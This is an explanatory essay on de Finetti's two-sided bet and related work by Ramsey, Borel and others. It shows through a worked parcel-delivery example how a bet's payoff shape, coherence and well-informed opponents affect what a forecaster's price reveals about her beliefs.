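# De Finetti's two-sided bet: how the shape of a bet's payoff decides what it reveals about a forecaster's beliefs

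## What a bet can measure: payoffs, expected value and one example forecaster

Belief elicitation means getting a person to put a number on what they believe, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, next quarter's sales or how many days a parcel will take to arrive. One way is to offer the person bets and see which ones they accept. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, developed the modern form of this idea independently. Ramsey wrote his version down in 1926. De Finetti had his by 1928 and published first, in 1930. Both took a probability to be one person's degree of belief, so two reasonable people with the same evidence may hold different probabilities for the same event.

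De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, called betting prices "the most practical and convenient way" to measure probability. He used a two-sided bet, in which one person names a price and the other decides whether to buy or sell at it. One price fully describes a belief about a single event, such as rain tomorrow. A belief about a quantity takes more than one number to describe, and the number a bettor gives depends on how the bet pays.

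### Why bet instead of asking

Ramsey measured a belief by how far a person will act on it, and he chose betting as the action because a bet's odds give a number. He thought this less artificial than it looks, since anyone who walks to the station is in effect betting that a train will run. He could imagine an instrument that would read off a degree of belief from the body, but nobody had one. He also considered having people judge the strength of a belief by how strongly they feel it, but rejected this because the firmest beliefs come with hardly any feeling. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread, which he eats because he is quite sure that it will nourish him, though he feels nothing about it.

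Gillies accepts this for many beliefs, but he makes an exception for universal scientific laws. A bet needs an outcome that somebody can check, and no number of confirming cases could win a bet that a universal law is true, though one counterexample would lose it.

The other reason for betting is that it penalizes exaggeration. A pundit who privately thinks a candidate has a 60% chance can announce 90% without losing any money. If the same pundit has to pay $90 for a ticket worth $100 should the candidate win, the pundit loses $30 on average. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Mother Jones quoted in *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, wanted newspapers to use bets for this reason. He proposed that the *Times* bet part of the forecaster Nate Silver's salary at the odds implied by Silver's own model, choose the side at random, and tell Silver which side only after the election.

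In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) asked more than 6,000 American firms to forecast their next quarter's revenue through a payments company, then checked the answers against that company's records. Only 18% of the forecasts came within 10% of the truth, and on average the firms were 16% too optimistic. The researchers also randomly varied the payment for an accurate forecast, from nothing to $400. In the $400 group, average over-optimism fell by about three quarters, which suggests that owners knew about some of it and could drop it when it cost them money. Accuracy hardly improved, since the payment could not supply knowledge that the owners lacked. Each extra $100 raised the share of forecasts within 10% of the truth by 0.9 percentage points, and the gain did not last into later rounds.

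Laboratory results are mixed too. Healy (2026), in *Why Incentivize??*, a lecture on experimental methods, lists several studies in which payment brought people's stated probabilities closer to the correct ones, and some in which it had no effect or made them worse. In one comparison, unpaid subjects were more likely than paid ones to give an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Complicated payment rules seem to be part of the problem. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a widely admired rule for rewarding honest probabilities and found that people's answers were further from the truth when they had information about the incentives. The blog post *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an online experiment with two such rules. Both took participants longer than stating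 a belief without them, and neither made the answers more accurate on average.

So an experimenter in a hurry may do well enough by asking forecasters for their probabilities. The bet is still useful because it gives the question a meaning. "How likely is it?" is vague, but somebody can act on the answer to "At what price would you buy this ticket?"

### Ann and her parcel

Ann, an invented forecaster, is waiting for a parcel. She gives a 30% chance to its taking 2 days, 30% to 3 days, 20% to 4 days and 20% to 10 days, the last in case customs holds it up. Real people do not have such exact probabilities in mind, and de Finetti, as Gillies reports, conceded that exact degrees of belief are a fiction. He thought it a useful one, like the precise values that anyone assumes when applying mathematics to a measured quantity. Ann's probabilities stay fixed from here on, so any change in her answer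 from one bet to another must come from the bet.

Ann's list of outcomes and chances is a probability distribution. Its **cumulative distribution** gives, for any number of days, the chance that the parcel takes that long or less. For 2 days it is 30%, for 3 days 30 + 30 = 60%, for 4 days 80%, and for 10 days 100%. Its graph looks like a staircase, and her chance of waiting more than 4 days is the gap between the third step and 100%, which is 100 − 80 = 20%.

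A **quantile** is the number of days at which the staircase first reaches a given share. Ann's 25% quantile is 2 days, her 75% quantile is 4 and her 90% quantile is 10. The **median** is the 50% quantile. Ann's is 3 days, because the staircase is at 30% after 2 days and 60% after 3. One step lands exactly on 80%, so any number from 4 to 10 could serve as the 80% quantile. Taking the lowest number in such cases is a convention.

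For the **mean**, Ann multiplies each outcome by its chance and adds up the results:

0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 2.0 = 4.3 days.

The customs case has only a 20% chance, yet it contributes nearly half of the total. If Ann thought customs would take 20 days instead of 10, her mean would rise to 6.3 but her median would stay at 3, because the median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it and not on how far away that probability is.

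### The payoff of a bet

A **payoff function** gives what a bettor wins or loses for each possible outcome. Its graph shows the outcome along the bottom and money up the side, with a horizontal line at zero separating gains from losses. The **expected value** of a bet is its mean payoff, calculated by multiplying each payoff by the chance of getting it and adding the results. Healy (2026), in *Incentive Compatible Belief Elicitation*, gives the simplest case. For someone who gives an event a 60% chance, a ticket paying $100 if it happens has an expected value of 0.6 × $100 = $60, and a ticket paying $100 if it does not happen has an expected value of $40.

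We offer Ann two bets that the parcel will take longer than 4 days. In the first, she wins $1 if it takes more than 4 days and loses $1 otherwise. A graph of her payoff against delivery time is flat at −$1 up to 4 days, then jumps to +$1 and stays there. In the second, she receives $1 for every day beyond 4 and pays $1 for every day short of it. The graph of this payoff is a straight line that slopes upward and crosses zero at 4 days.

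| Days | Ann's chance | Cumulative chance | Step bet | Straight-line bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 30% | −$1 | −$2 |
| 3 | 30% | 60% | −$1 | −$1 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | −$1 | $0 |
| 10 | 20% | 100% | +$1 | +$6 |
| Expected value | | | −$0.60 | +$0.30 |

Ann turns down the first bet and would happily take the other side, but she accepts the second. Both decisions follow from the same beliefs, though they may look contradictory because one favors a quick delivery and the other a slow one. The step bet depends only on whether the parcel takes more or less than 4 days, and Ann thinks it will probably take less. The straight-line bet also depends on how far the delivery time is from 4 days, and a 10-day wait would pay her six times as much as a 3-day wait would cost her.

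The same thing happens if the bets are set at any other number of days between her median of 3 and her mean of 4.3. The shape of the payoff matters because her median and mean differ. If Ann had given 25% to 2 days, 50% to 3 and 25% to 4, both would be 3, and both bets would stop being attractive at the same point.

Forecasters run into this gap even when nobody is betting. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who observe that surveys ask forecasters for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some may answer with a mean, others with a median. Gneiting uses a simulation to show that the ranking of forecasters can depend on how they are scored. He generated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters on them. The statistician knew the process that generated the values and stated the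 true mean every day, while the optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had a lower average squared error than the pessimist (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), which is the average distance between forecast and outcome.

The statistician knew everything there was to know about the asset's value but scored worse than a constant forecast. The asset's values are lopsided, like Ann's delivery times, with a median less than half the mean. The median is the forecast with the smallest expected absolute error, and a forecaster with the same knowledge who stated it scored 0.86.

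One response is to stop asking for means. Healy, in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a web page of ready-made screens for experimenters, argues that a mean is a calculated quantity and "not a real thing", and that paying people to report it truthfully requires extra assumptions. Healy prefers to pay $10 for a correct guess, which rewards people for reporting the mode, the single most likely value. Ann has two modes, 2 days and 3 days, each at 30%, so that payment gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. If a guess within one day of the truth also earns the $10, she should say 3, which wins unless the answer is 10 days. The firms' reward for coming within 10% of actual revenue also pays for any guess close enough to the truth, so the best answer to it need not be a mean or a median.

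Healy's advice suits a laboratory, where the experimenter mainly wants a number that subjects can give honestly. But a shop that pays $100 for each day a parcel is on the road needs the mean number of days to set its budget. Given Ann's beliefs, it should budget $430 per parcel, whereas her median would give $300.

### The working assumption

All these calculations assume that Ann judges a bet only by its expected value, which economists call being **risk-neutral**. She would be indifferent between $50 and an even chance of $100. Many people would prefer one to the other. We can later drop the assumption by comparing bets with draws from an urn.

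Until then, small stakes make it easier to accept. Gillies requires the stake to be small relative to the bettor's wealth, because it would be unreasonable to ask someone with total savings of £500 to bet it all on tomorrow's weather. Ramsey worried that people would not bother with very small sums. Gillies thinks that an experimenter can usually find a sum large enough to make the bettor think but too small to do any damage.

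The calculations also assume that Ann works out her best answer and gives it, but real bettors may not. Healy's lecture includes preliminary results from an experiment with a deliberately faulty payment rule. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not did best by answering 0, and anyone who thought it more likely than not did best by answering 100, so Ann would have given one of those two answers every time. More than thirty subjects discussed their answers with a partner over chat. One of them brought up this strategy, and the partner dismissed it.

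## De Finetti's two-sided bet on a single event

In *La prévision* (1937), de Finetti based his theory of probability on the two-sided bet, which has three steps.

1. The forecaster names a price *p* for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not.
2. The opponent chooses a stake *S*, which can be positive or negative. If *S* is positive, the forecaster buys that many tickets at the price *p*. If it is negative, the forecaster sells them.
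3. When the outcome is known, the forecaster gains *S* × (outcome − *p*), where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

An experimenter asks Ann to price a ticket that pays $1 if her parcel takes 3 days or longer. Her probability for this is 30 + 20 + 20 = 70%, so the ticket is worth $0.70 to her. If she names a price of $0.60, the opponent can buy the ticket from her. She then loses $0.40 if the parcel takes 3 days or longer and keeps $0.60 if it comes in 2 days, so she expects to lose 0.7 × $0.40 − 0.3 × $0.60 = $0.10 a ticket, or $5 if the opponent buys 50. If she names $0.80, the opponent can sell to her instead, and she again expects to lose $0.10 a ticket.

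| Price Ann names | Ann expects, if the opponent sells to her | Ann expects, if the opponent buys from her |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | +$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| $0.60 | +$0.10 | −$0.10 |
| $0.70 | $0 | $0 |
| $0.80 | −$0.10 | +$0.10 |

Her **fair price** is $0.70, the only price at which she expects zero gain whether she buys or sells.

Ann must name her price before the opponent chooses a side, without knowing which side it will be. Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, compares her with a share dealer. If a customer says "I want to sell 100 BP shares, what are they worth?", the dealer will quote a low value in the hope of buying them cheaply. If the customer wants to buy, the dealer will quote a high value. A dealer who does not know which the customer wants has a reason to quote the true figure. Real dealers avoid the problem by quoting one price for buying and a higher one for selling, but de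 Finetti's forecaster has to be willing to buy or sell at a single price.

De Finetti had already described the forecaster as a kind of bookmaker in a 1931 Italian essay. Maggis (2023) translates the main passage in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*. In that passage, de Finetti granted that love or fear of risk may influence the terms of a single bet more than belief does. He thought this would no longer be true of a bookmaker who must accept any bet in either direction on the same terms. He was right that such a bookmaker cannot tilt the price toward a favorite side. But a dislike of risk can still affect the price, and removing that effect takes a different kind of comparison, one that uses an urn.

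### What the honest price earns

At $0.70 Ann expects to gain nothing. She is like a child who cuts a cake and lets another child choose first. Cutting down the middle guarantees the cutter half, but she can do better if she knows the other child only cares about the icing.

Suppose Ann's neighbor chooses the side, and she knows he gives the event only a 50% chance. He will sell to her at any price above $0.50. At her honest price of $0.70, she expects to break even and he expects to make $0.20 by his own beliefs. If she names $0.55, he still sells, and she expects to make $0.15. Her price is now mostly a guess about his opinion, and if he actually believes 60%, he will buy at $0.55 and she expects to lose $0.15. The honest price gives Ann the best result she can guarantee against any opponent, but she can expect more profit from a different price when she can predict her opponent. An opponent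 who knows more about the parcel than she does complicates this further.

Hiding the side from Ann is not enough to make her honest either. If a coin decides whether she buys or sells, then at a price of $0.60 she is equally likely to get a bet worth +$0.10 to her or one worth −$0.10. Her expected gain is zero at this and every other price. Tabarrok's plan to pick the side of Nate Silver's bet at random has this weakness, because Silver could have published any odds he liked without expecting to lose money. The bet gives Ann a reason to be honest only if she thinks her opponent is likely to pick the side that is worse for her.

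De Finetti came to see this difficulty himself. Diecidue and Wakker (2002), in *Dutch books*, report that he discussed it in a footnote to the 1964 English translation of the 1937 paper and again in his later treatise, *Theory of Probability*.

### Prices that lose money for certain

So far Ann only risks losing on average. A forecaster who prices several tickets can lose money no matter what happens, and the opponent can arrange this without having any opinion about the events.

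Suppose Ann prices a ticket on rain tomorrow at $0.60 and a ticket on no rain at $0.50. The opponent sells her one of each. She pays $1.10, exactly one of the tickets pays her $1, and she loses $0.10 whether or not it rains. If she had named $0.60 and $0.30, the opponent would have bought both tickets for $0.90 and collected $1 from her. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

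If Ann's prices are *p* for rain and 1 − *p* for no rain, the opponent cannot guarantee her a loss. Suppose the opponent chooses stakes *S* and *T* for these two bets. Ann gains (1 − *p*)(*S* − *T*) if it rains and −*p*(*S* − *T*) if it does not. These amounts are never both negative, so no choice of stakes makes her lose in both cases.

De Finetti called prices **coherent** if they cannot be combined into a certain loss. A combination that guarantees a loss is usually called a **Dutch book** in English. Nobody is sure where the name comes from. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Hájek mentions a story about canny Dutch merchants of the seventeenth century, which he considers speculative, and finds the phrase in print by 1955.

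The general theorem is that a set of prices is coherent exactly when it obeys the rules of probability. No price may be negative, a ticket on something certain must cost $1, and if two events cannot both happen, the price of a ticket on "one or the other" must equal the sum of their separate prices. Ann gives 30% to 2 days and 30% to 3 days, so she has to price "3 days or less" at $0.60. If she prices it at $0.50, the opponent buys that ticket from her and sells her the two separate ones. She has paid $0.60 and received $0.50, and anything she owes on the combined ticket is covered by the payout from one of the separate tickets, so she loses $0.10 whatever happens.

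The multiplication rule needs a conditional bet, which lapses, with the money returned, if some condition fails. Ramsey noted that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century. Ann gives 40% to a wait of more than 3 days and 20% to a wait of 10 days. Half of the cases in which she waits more than 3 days are therefore 10-day cases, so her price for "10 days, with a refund if it takes 3 days or less" should be $0.50. Suppose she names $0.60 and keeps her other prices. The stakes that Gillies uses in his proof then give this result:

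| Ann's bet | 2 or 3 days | 4 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells one ticket on "10 days" at $0.20 | +$0.20 | +$0.20 | −$0.80 |
| Buys one conditional ticket at $0.60 | $0 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Buys 0.6 of a ticket on "more than 3 days" at $0.40 | −$0.24 | +$0.36 | +$0.36 |
| Total | −$0.04 | −$0.04 | −$0.04 |

The argument also needs the converse, that people who follow the rules of probability cannot be made to lose for certain. Hájek points out that otherwise the danger of a certain loss would be no reason to follow the rules. He credits the converse to Kemeny and Lehman, who proved it independently in 1955, while Maggis attributes the whole theorem to de Finetti's 1931 essay.

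To prove this, we treat Ann's prices as probabilities. Each bet the opponent has made her buy or sell then has an expected value of zero, because she trades at a price equal to the probability. The expected total is therefore also zero. If she lost money in every case, it would be negative.

Coherence only requires that prices fit together, so a forecaster's prices can be coherent without being honest or well informed. Ann could name $0.60 for "3 days or longer" and $0.40 for "2 days" while believing 70% and 30%. No opponent could then make her lose for certain, but one who bought the first ticket would beat her on average. The experimenter has to rely on the threat of that average loss to make her state what she believes about a single event. Coherent prices can also be poorly informed. De Finetti used to have his students name prices for Italian football matches, and Gillies reports that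 the porter, whom De Finetti invited to join in, nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

Critics have concluded from this that de Finetti would accept any belief, however absurd, so long as it was consistent with the others. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, thinks they misread him. De Finetti also wanted people to reach their probabilities by reasoning carefully from all the information they had, though failing to do so does not by itself expose them to a sure loss.

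### From events to quantities

In *Theory of Probability* de Finetti extended the procedure from events to quantities. For any uncertain number, the forecaster names a price at which to buy or sell a payment equal to that number. He called this price the **prevision** of the quantity. An event is the special case of a quantity that can only be 1 or 0, and its prevision is its probability. Most textbooks work in the opposite order, starting with probabilities and using them to calculate expected values.

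De Finetti introduces the idea in the chapter *Prevision and Probability*, which opens by separating the logic of certainty from the logic of prevision. In Ann's case, the logic of certainty covers the fact that the parcel will take 2, 3, 4 or 10 days. This fact alone limits her prices. If a ticket pays $1 for each day of waiting, she would lose in every case by selling it for less than $2 or buying it for more than $10.

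Her prices for single outcomes determine how she should price the days ticket. That ticket pays the same as a bundle of two tickets on "2 days", three on "3 days", four on "4 days" and ten on "10 days". At her prices the bundle costs $4.30, which matches her mean of 4.3 days. If she priced the days ticket at $3, her median, the opponent would buy it from her for $3 and sell her the bundle for $4.30. The payouts would cancel, and she would lose $1.30 no matter when the parcel came.

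She has more freedom when she has named fewer prices. Suppose she has named only one, $0.60 for "3 days or less". The lowest mean compatible with it puts 60% on 2 days and 40% on 4 days, which gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8. The highest puts the 60% on 3 days and the 40% on 10 days, which gives 5.8. She can price the days ticket anywhere from $2.80 to $5.80 and stay coherent. De Finetti proved in his fundamental theorem of prevision that, in general, the prices already named leave an interval of coherent prices for each new ticket.

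Financial economists arrived at much the same mathematics in the 1970s. They found that a market's prices leave no room for arbitrage, a profit without risk, when some set of probabilities makes every price an expected value. Maggis quotes a judgment that this result is de Finetti's theorem, forty years later, "with discounting thrown in".

The match is not exact, because de Finetti ruled out less than the economists did. If Ann prices the 10-day ticket at zero and splits the full dollar among the other outcomes, she can lose $1 by giving that ticket away and can never gain from it. Her prices are still coherent, because she does not lose in every case. With infinitely many outcomes, a ticket might always pay more than zero and at most a dollar, but have no smallest payout above zero. Anyone who sells it for nothing is certain to lose something, but de Finetti's definition only excludes losses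 of at least some fixed size, so zero counts as a coherent price. This second case cannot arise for Ann, because with four possible delivery times, a loss in every case always has a smallest size.

### Ramsey's and Borel's versions

In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey called the betting method "fundamentally sound" but inexact. People may enjoy or dislike the excitement of betting, and an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Offering the bet might also change the person's opinion, he wrote, just as putting a charge into an electric field to measure it can disturb the field.

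Ramsey wanted a measure of belief that would work for any action. In one of his examples, a traveler at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right, and sees somebody across the fields who could tell him. The more confident he is, the shorter the distance he would walk to ask. Suppose that arriving at the right place is worth 10 to him and arriving at the wrong one is worth 0. If the longest walk he would make is as bad for him as losing 3, he is indifferent between asking, which gives him a certain 10 − 3 = 7, and carrying on with a chance of 10. His belief that he has picked the right road is therefore 70%.

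This only works if the traveler's likes and dislikes already have numbers. To supply them, Ramsey looked for a proposition whose truth the person does not care about for its own sake. If the person does not mind whether they get the better of two outcomes when the proposition is true or when it is false, their degree of belief in it is one half. Ramsey could then use the proposition as an even chance to compare the gaps between outcomes, put the outcomes on a scale, and work out the person's other degrees of belief from their choices.

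In Ramsey's scheme, a person chooses between options without naming a price, and no opponent picks a side, so there is nobody to outguess. But the person must be able to rank whole possible courses of the world. Gillies considers this a fantasy compared with the "realistic possibility" of betting £1 on rain, and prefers de Finetti's early method, which uses small sums of money.

Certain loss also plays a smaller part in Ramsey's argument than in de Finetti's. Ramsey derived the rules of probability from consistent preferences, and only then added that someone who broke those rules "could have a book made against him by a cunning better".

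The French mathematician Émile Borel defined probability as degree of belief slightly before de Finetti, in a 1924 review of a book by the economist John Maynard Keynes, according to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability*. To measure it, Borel would let a person choose between a prize if the event happens and the same prize for a particular throw of dice. Someone who would rather bet on rain than on a one-in-three throw must think that rain is more than one-third likely. Both bets have the same prize, so a taste or distaste for gambling should affect them equally.

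### Whether a betting price is a belief

Ann's price can change without her belief changing. She may give her party a good chance of winning an election but refuse to pay much for a ticket on it, because her husband hates her betting on politics. Hájek has a similar case about a couple, and another about the CIA. You may think that if the CIA were spying on you, you would be very unlikely ever to find out, since the agency is good at hiding such things. Someone then offers you a bet that pays a dollar if you find out and is called off if the CIA isn't spying on you. You should pay nearly the full dollar for it even though your belief is close to zero, because you will know by the time anyone can settle the bet.

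Ramsey used his electric charge analogy to warn about cases like these. Eriksson and Rabinowicz, in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, treat them as the basic problem with the whole approach. A betting price reflects how likely you think the event would be if you bet on it, which may differ from how likely you think it is.

The threat of losing money also may not explain what is wrong with incoherent prices. Most people never meet a bookmaker who would exploit them, and could turn the bets down if they did. Even if the losses were real, they might show only that a belief is expensive to hold. The philosopher David Christensen, whom Hájek cites, imagines a Thought Police that tortures everyone who violates the rules of probability. The torture would be an excellent reason to obey the rules, but it would not show that anything was wrong with the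 beliefs.

Defenders of the argument, starting with Ramsey, reply that the loss is only a sign of an inconsistency in how Ann values things. A ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain are together certain to pay $1. Ann values that dollar at $1.10 when it is offered as two tickets and at $1 when it is offered whole, so she has given two values to one thing, whether or not a bookmaker takes advantage of it. The reply seems right to me for Ann's two tickets, though it assumes that the price of a bundle has to be the sum of the prices of its parts.

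Diecidue and Wakker show where that assumption is doubtful. Someone might reasonably prefer a sure $9 to a bet that pays $20 if a coin lands heads, and also prefer $9 to a bet that pays $20 if it lands tails. Together these choices bring in $18, while the two rejected bets would have brought in a certain $20. Similarly, a roulette player who likes a $1 bet on each of the 37 numbers would lose $1 by making all of them, since one bet wins $35 and the other 36 lose $1 each. Diecidue and Wakker regard the roulette player as irrational but find the coin preferences natural, because each coin bet insures against losing the other.

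Diecidue and Wakker also restate de Finetti's argument for one person with no opponent. If that person can rank all gambles, has a fair price for each, and has no set of preferences that adds up to a sure loss, then they must maximize expected value with a unique set of probabilities. This version avoids guessing what an opponent will do, but it still assumes that the values of separate bets add up, which Diecidue and Wakker consider reasonable for small sums.

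The most serious charge against de Finetti is that he defined belief as betting behavior. If he did, the husband and the CIA would be counterexamples, since the prices they produce are plainly not beliefs. De Finetti gave readers reason to think he did define it this way. He asked for an "operational definition" of probability and admired the physicist Percy Bridgman, who wanted to define every physical quantity by the procedure for measuring it. Suppes, in *Some philosophical reflections on de Finetti’s thought*, notes that de Finetti refers to Bridgman explicitly in his Paris lectures.

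Berkovitz argues that de Finetti meant bets only as a way of measuring opinions that people already have. De Finetti wrote that people's observable decisions serve to test their unobservable opinions. On this reading, a bet can mismeasure an opinion just as a voltmeter can misread a voltage, and the error is no objection to the concept being measured. De Finetti saw probabilities as instruments for dealing with uncertainty, which have to be measurable and useful but do not need a definition. This also explains why he gave probabilities only to events that somebody can verify. A bet on an event that nobody can check never pays out, so an incoherent price for it never loses anyone money, and an expectation about the event is no help in planning. Gillies treats universal laws as an exception to the betting method, whereas de Finetti had built the restriction to verifiable events into his theory.

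Berkovitz makes a point that weakens his own case. People often have no opinion about an event until somebody offers them a bet on it, and thinking about the offer produces the number they give. De Finetti's procedure may still be a good way to get that number, but in such cases it is hard to call it a measurement, because measuring something requires that it already existed.

Still, the best evidence for Berkovitz's reading is de Finetti's change of mind. De Finetti worried that a forecaster facing an opponent might have reasons to name a price other than the honest one, as Ann does with her neighbor. That worry makes sense only if the belief is separate from the price. If the price defined the belief, Ann's $0.55 would be her probability, and she could not be misstating it. In his later work he dropped the opponent and used a penalty that depends on the stated number and the outcome, and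 Berkovitz finds no sign that he thought he was changing what probability meant. In one of his last papers, which Gillies quotes, he wrote that betting belongs to "the Theory of Games".

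## What happens when the opponent knows more

Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, quotes a 1964 footnote in which de Finetti warned that the people betting against a forecaster might "have better information" or even know the outcome. Ann's price already differed from her belief when she knew her neighbor's opinion, and it differs much more when the opponent knows when the parcel will arrive.

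### When Ann knows what her opponent thinks

Ann is pricing the same ticket on "3 days or longer", which is worth $0.70 to her. This time her neighbor gives it only a 40% chance, and Ann knows this but keeps her own estimate. She names $0.41, he sells, and she expects to make $14.50 on 50 tickets.

An experimenter who read the price as Ann's belief would write down 41%, which is one percentage point above the neighbor's opinion. Ann would name the same price whether she believed 60% or 95%. If she believed 10%, she would name $0.39 and the neighbor would buy. The experimenter learns what the neighbor thinks, and whether Ann's belief is higher or lower than his.

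Usually Ann would have to guess his opinion. Let *F* be the chance, as she sees it, that his probability is below her price *q*. In that case he sells to her and she gains 0.70 − *q*. Otherwise he buys, and she gains *q* − 0.70. Her expected gain is

*F*(0.70 − *q*) + (1 − *F*)(*q* − 0.70) = (0.70 − *q*)(2*F* − 1).

Her expected gain is positive when the price lies between her own probability and the median of her guesses about his. If she thinks every opinion from 0 to 100% is equally likely, *F* equals *q*, and her best price is $0.60, halfway between the median of $0.50 and her own $0.70. She then expects to gain $0.02 a ticket. Naming $0.70 is best only if she thinks he is as likely to be above 70% as below it. To work out her belief from her price, the experimenter would need to know her guesses about her neighbor's probability.

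### An opponent who knows the outcome

Now suppose Ann's opponent works at the courier's depot and knows the delivery day. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, analyze a bet against an expert like this. If the parcel takes 3 days or longer, he buys the ticket at *q* and collects $1, so Ann loses 1 − *q*. If it takes 2 days, he sells her a worthless ticket and she loses *q*. If she gives the event a probability *p*, her expected loss per ticket is

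*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*).

The average loss is a straight line when plotted against the price, so the smallest loss is always at one end. When *p* is above one half, the line slopes down and the best price is $1. When *p* is below one half, it slopes up and the best price is $0. At exactly one half, every price loses $0.50 on average.

Ann's expected loss is 0.70 − 0.40*q*, which is $0.42 at her honest price of $0.70 and $0.30 at a price of $1. At $1 she loses nothing in the 70% of cases where the parcel is slow, because the expert can't profit by paying $1 for a ticket worth $1. Someone who believed 51% or 99% would also name $1, so the price reveals only which side of one half the forecaster's belief is on.

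Ann's loss to the expert is always the distance between her price and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so the price that minimizes her expected loss is the median. If the outcome has a 70% chance of being 1 and a 30% chance of being 0, the median is 1, so her best price is 1.

Coherent prices don't protect the forecaster from an expert who chooses his stake after learning the outcome. He wins every time, so he will bet as much as the rules allow.

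### Separate prices for buying and selling

The statistician C. A. B. Smith proposed in 1961 that a forecaster should name two prices for a bet, one for buying and a higher one for selling. Peter Walley later built a general theory of imprecise probabilities around this idea. The textbook chapter *Financial risk measurement* gives the standard definitions. A **lower prevision** is the highest price at which someone would buy, and an **upper prevision** is the lowest price at which they would sell. De Finetti's prevision is the special case in which the two are equal.

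The main reason for having two prices is that beliefs may be vague. Ann's 70% is exact by assumption, but a real person might only be able to say that the chance is between 60% and 80%. That person would buy the ticket for up to $0.60, sell it for $0.80 or more, and refuse to do either at prices in between. For a ticket on "2 days", the buying and selling prices are $0.20 and $0.40, because selling the first ticket for $0.80 has the same result as buying the second for $0.20. The two buying prices add up to only $0.80, but nobody can profit from the gap, because an opponent who sold this person both tickets would receive $0.80 and owe $1.

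A forecaster can also protect herself from the expert by setting separate prices for buying and selling. If she buys at *b* and sells at *a*, her expected loss is *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*. Neither term can be negative, and both are zero when she buys at $0 and sells at $1.

| Ann's prices | Loss if 3 days or longer | Loss if 2 days | Expected loss at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 for both | $1.00 | $0 | $0.70 |
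| $0.70 for both | $0.30 | $0.70 | $0.42 |
| $1 for both | $0 | $1.00 | $0.30 |
| Buys at $0.60, sells at $0.80 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.32 |
| Buys at $0, sells at $1 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A modest gap between the prices isn't enough. Buying at $0.60 and selling at $0.80 costs her slightly more than a single price of $1 would. Only the widest gap, buying at $0 and selling at $1, is safe, and it is the best choice for any forecaster who isn't certain. Forecasters who put the probability at 5% and at 95% will both quote those prices, so, as Schervish and colleagues point out, the experimenter learns even less than from a single price.

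Even against weaker opponents, the gap between a person's buying and selling prices is a poor measure of how vague their beliefs are. Morris cites the economist Edward Leamer, who noted that people choosing their own prices have strategic reasons to quote two different ones, even if they would happily bet either way at a single price. Ann, for example, has an exact belief but could still offer to buy from her neighbor at $0.41 and sell at $0.99.

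### How traders set the gap

Traders routinely state their opinions as pairs of prices. Kythe, a programmer who works in finance, describes this in the blog post *Making Markets*. A trader who is "40 at 60" on a coin landing heads will pay $40 for a contract that pays $100 on heads, and will sell the same contract for $60. Kythe suggests basing each price on the probability you would hold after learning that somebody wanted to bet against you at that price.

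Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that her opponent works at the depot. Otherwise he is a customer who knows nothing and is equally likely to buy or sell. Out of 100 such opponents, 20 know the answer, and 14 of them buy and 6 sell. The other 80 split into 40 buyers and 40 sellers, and in each group the ticket pays off in 28 cases. The ticket pays off in 14 + 28 = 42 of the 54 cases where the opponent buys, or 78%, and in 28 of the 46 cases where he sells, or 61%. So Ann breaks even if she buys at $0.61 and sells at $0.78.

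| Chance that the opponent knows | Ann buys at | Ann sells at |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| 20% | $0.61 | $0.78 |
| 50% | $0.44 | $0.88 |
| 100% | $0 | $1.00 |

If she offered her opponent any better price on either side, she would expect to lose money on that side. The first row is for an opponent who knows nothing, and the last is for the expert from the depot.

An experimenter who knew that Ann had set her prices this way could recover her belief. A 78% chance means odds of about 3.5 to 1, and a 61% chance means odds of about 1.56 to 1. Their product is about 5.44, the square of 2.33, and odds of 2.33 to 1 mean a 70% chance. This method works for the second and third rows too, but not for the last. It also assumes that the ignorant customers buy and sell equally often, and that Ann doesn't widen the gap further to make a profit.

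Kythe gives several examples where the starting belief is 50% but the gap between the prices varies. For a coin flipped by a website, the prices can be close together. On whether the tenth digit of pi is even, Kythe would start at "0 at 100", because somebody else might count faster. After counting the digits, Kythe would quote a narrow gap. On whether the full name of Estonia's head of state has an even number of letters, the gap depends on who is asking, and Kythe would quote an Estonian "0 at 100".

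The gap also depends on factors unrelated to the event or to what the opponent knows. The opponent may forget to pay, a large loss may hurt more than an equal gain helps, and the stake may be tied up for years. A wide gap can therefore come from a vague belief, a well-informed opponent or an unreliable one.

### Learning from an offer to bet

An opponent's willingness to bet is evidence about the subject of the bet. Borel made this point about poker in a review of Keynes that Morris quotes. A large bet suggests that the player has a good hand, so the bet changes the judgment it is about. Morris also quotes a textbook by the statistician John Hartigan, who imagines announcing a 95% chance of rain to a room full of meteorologists. They all rush over waving money, and Hartigan asks whether you wouldn't then change your probability.

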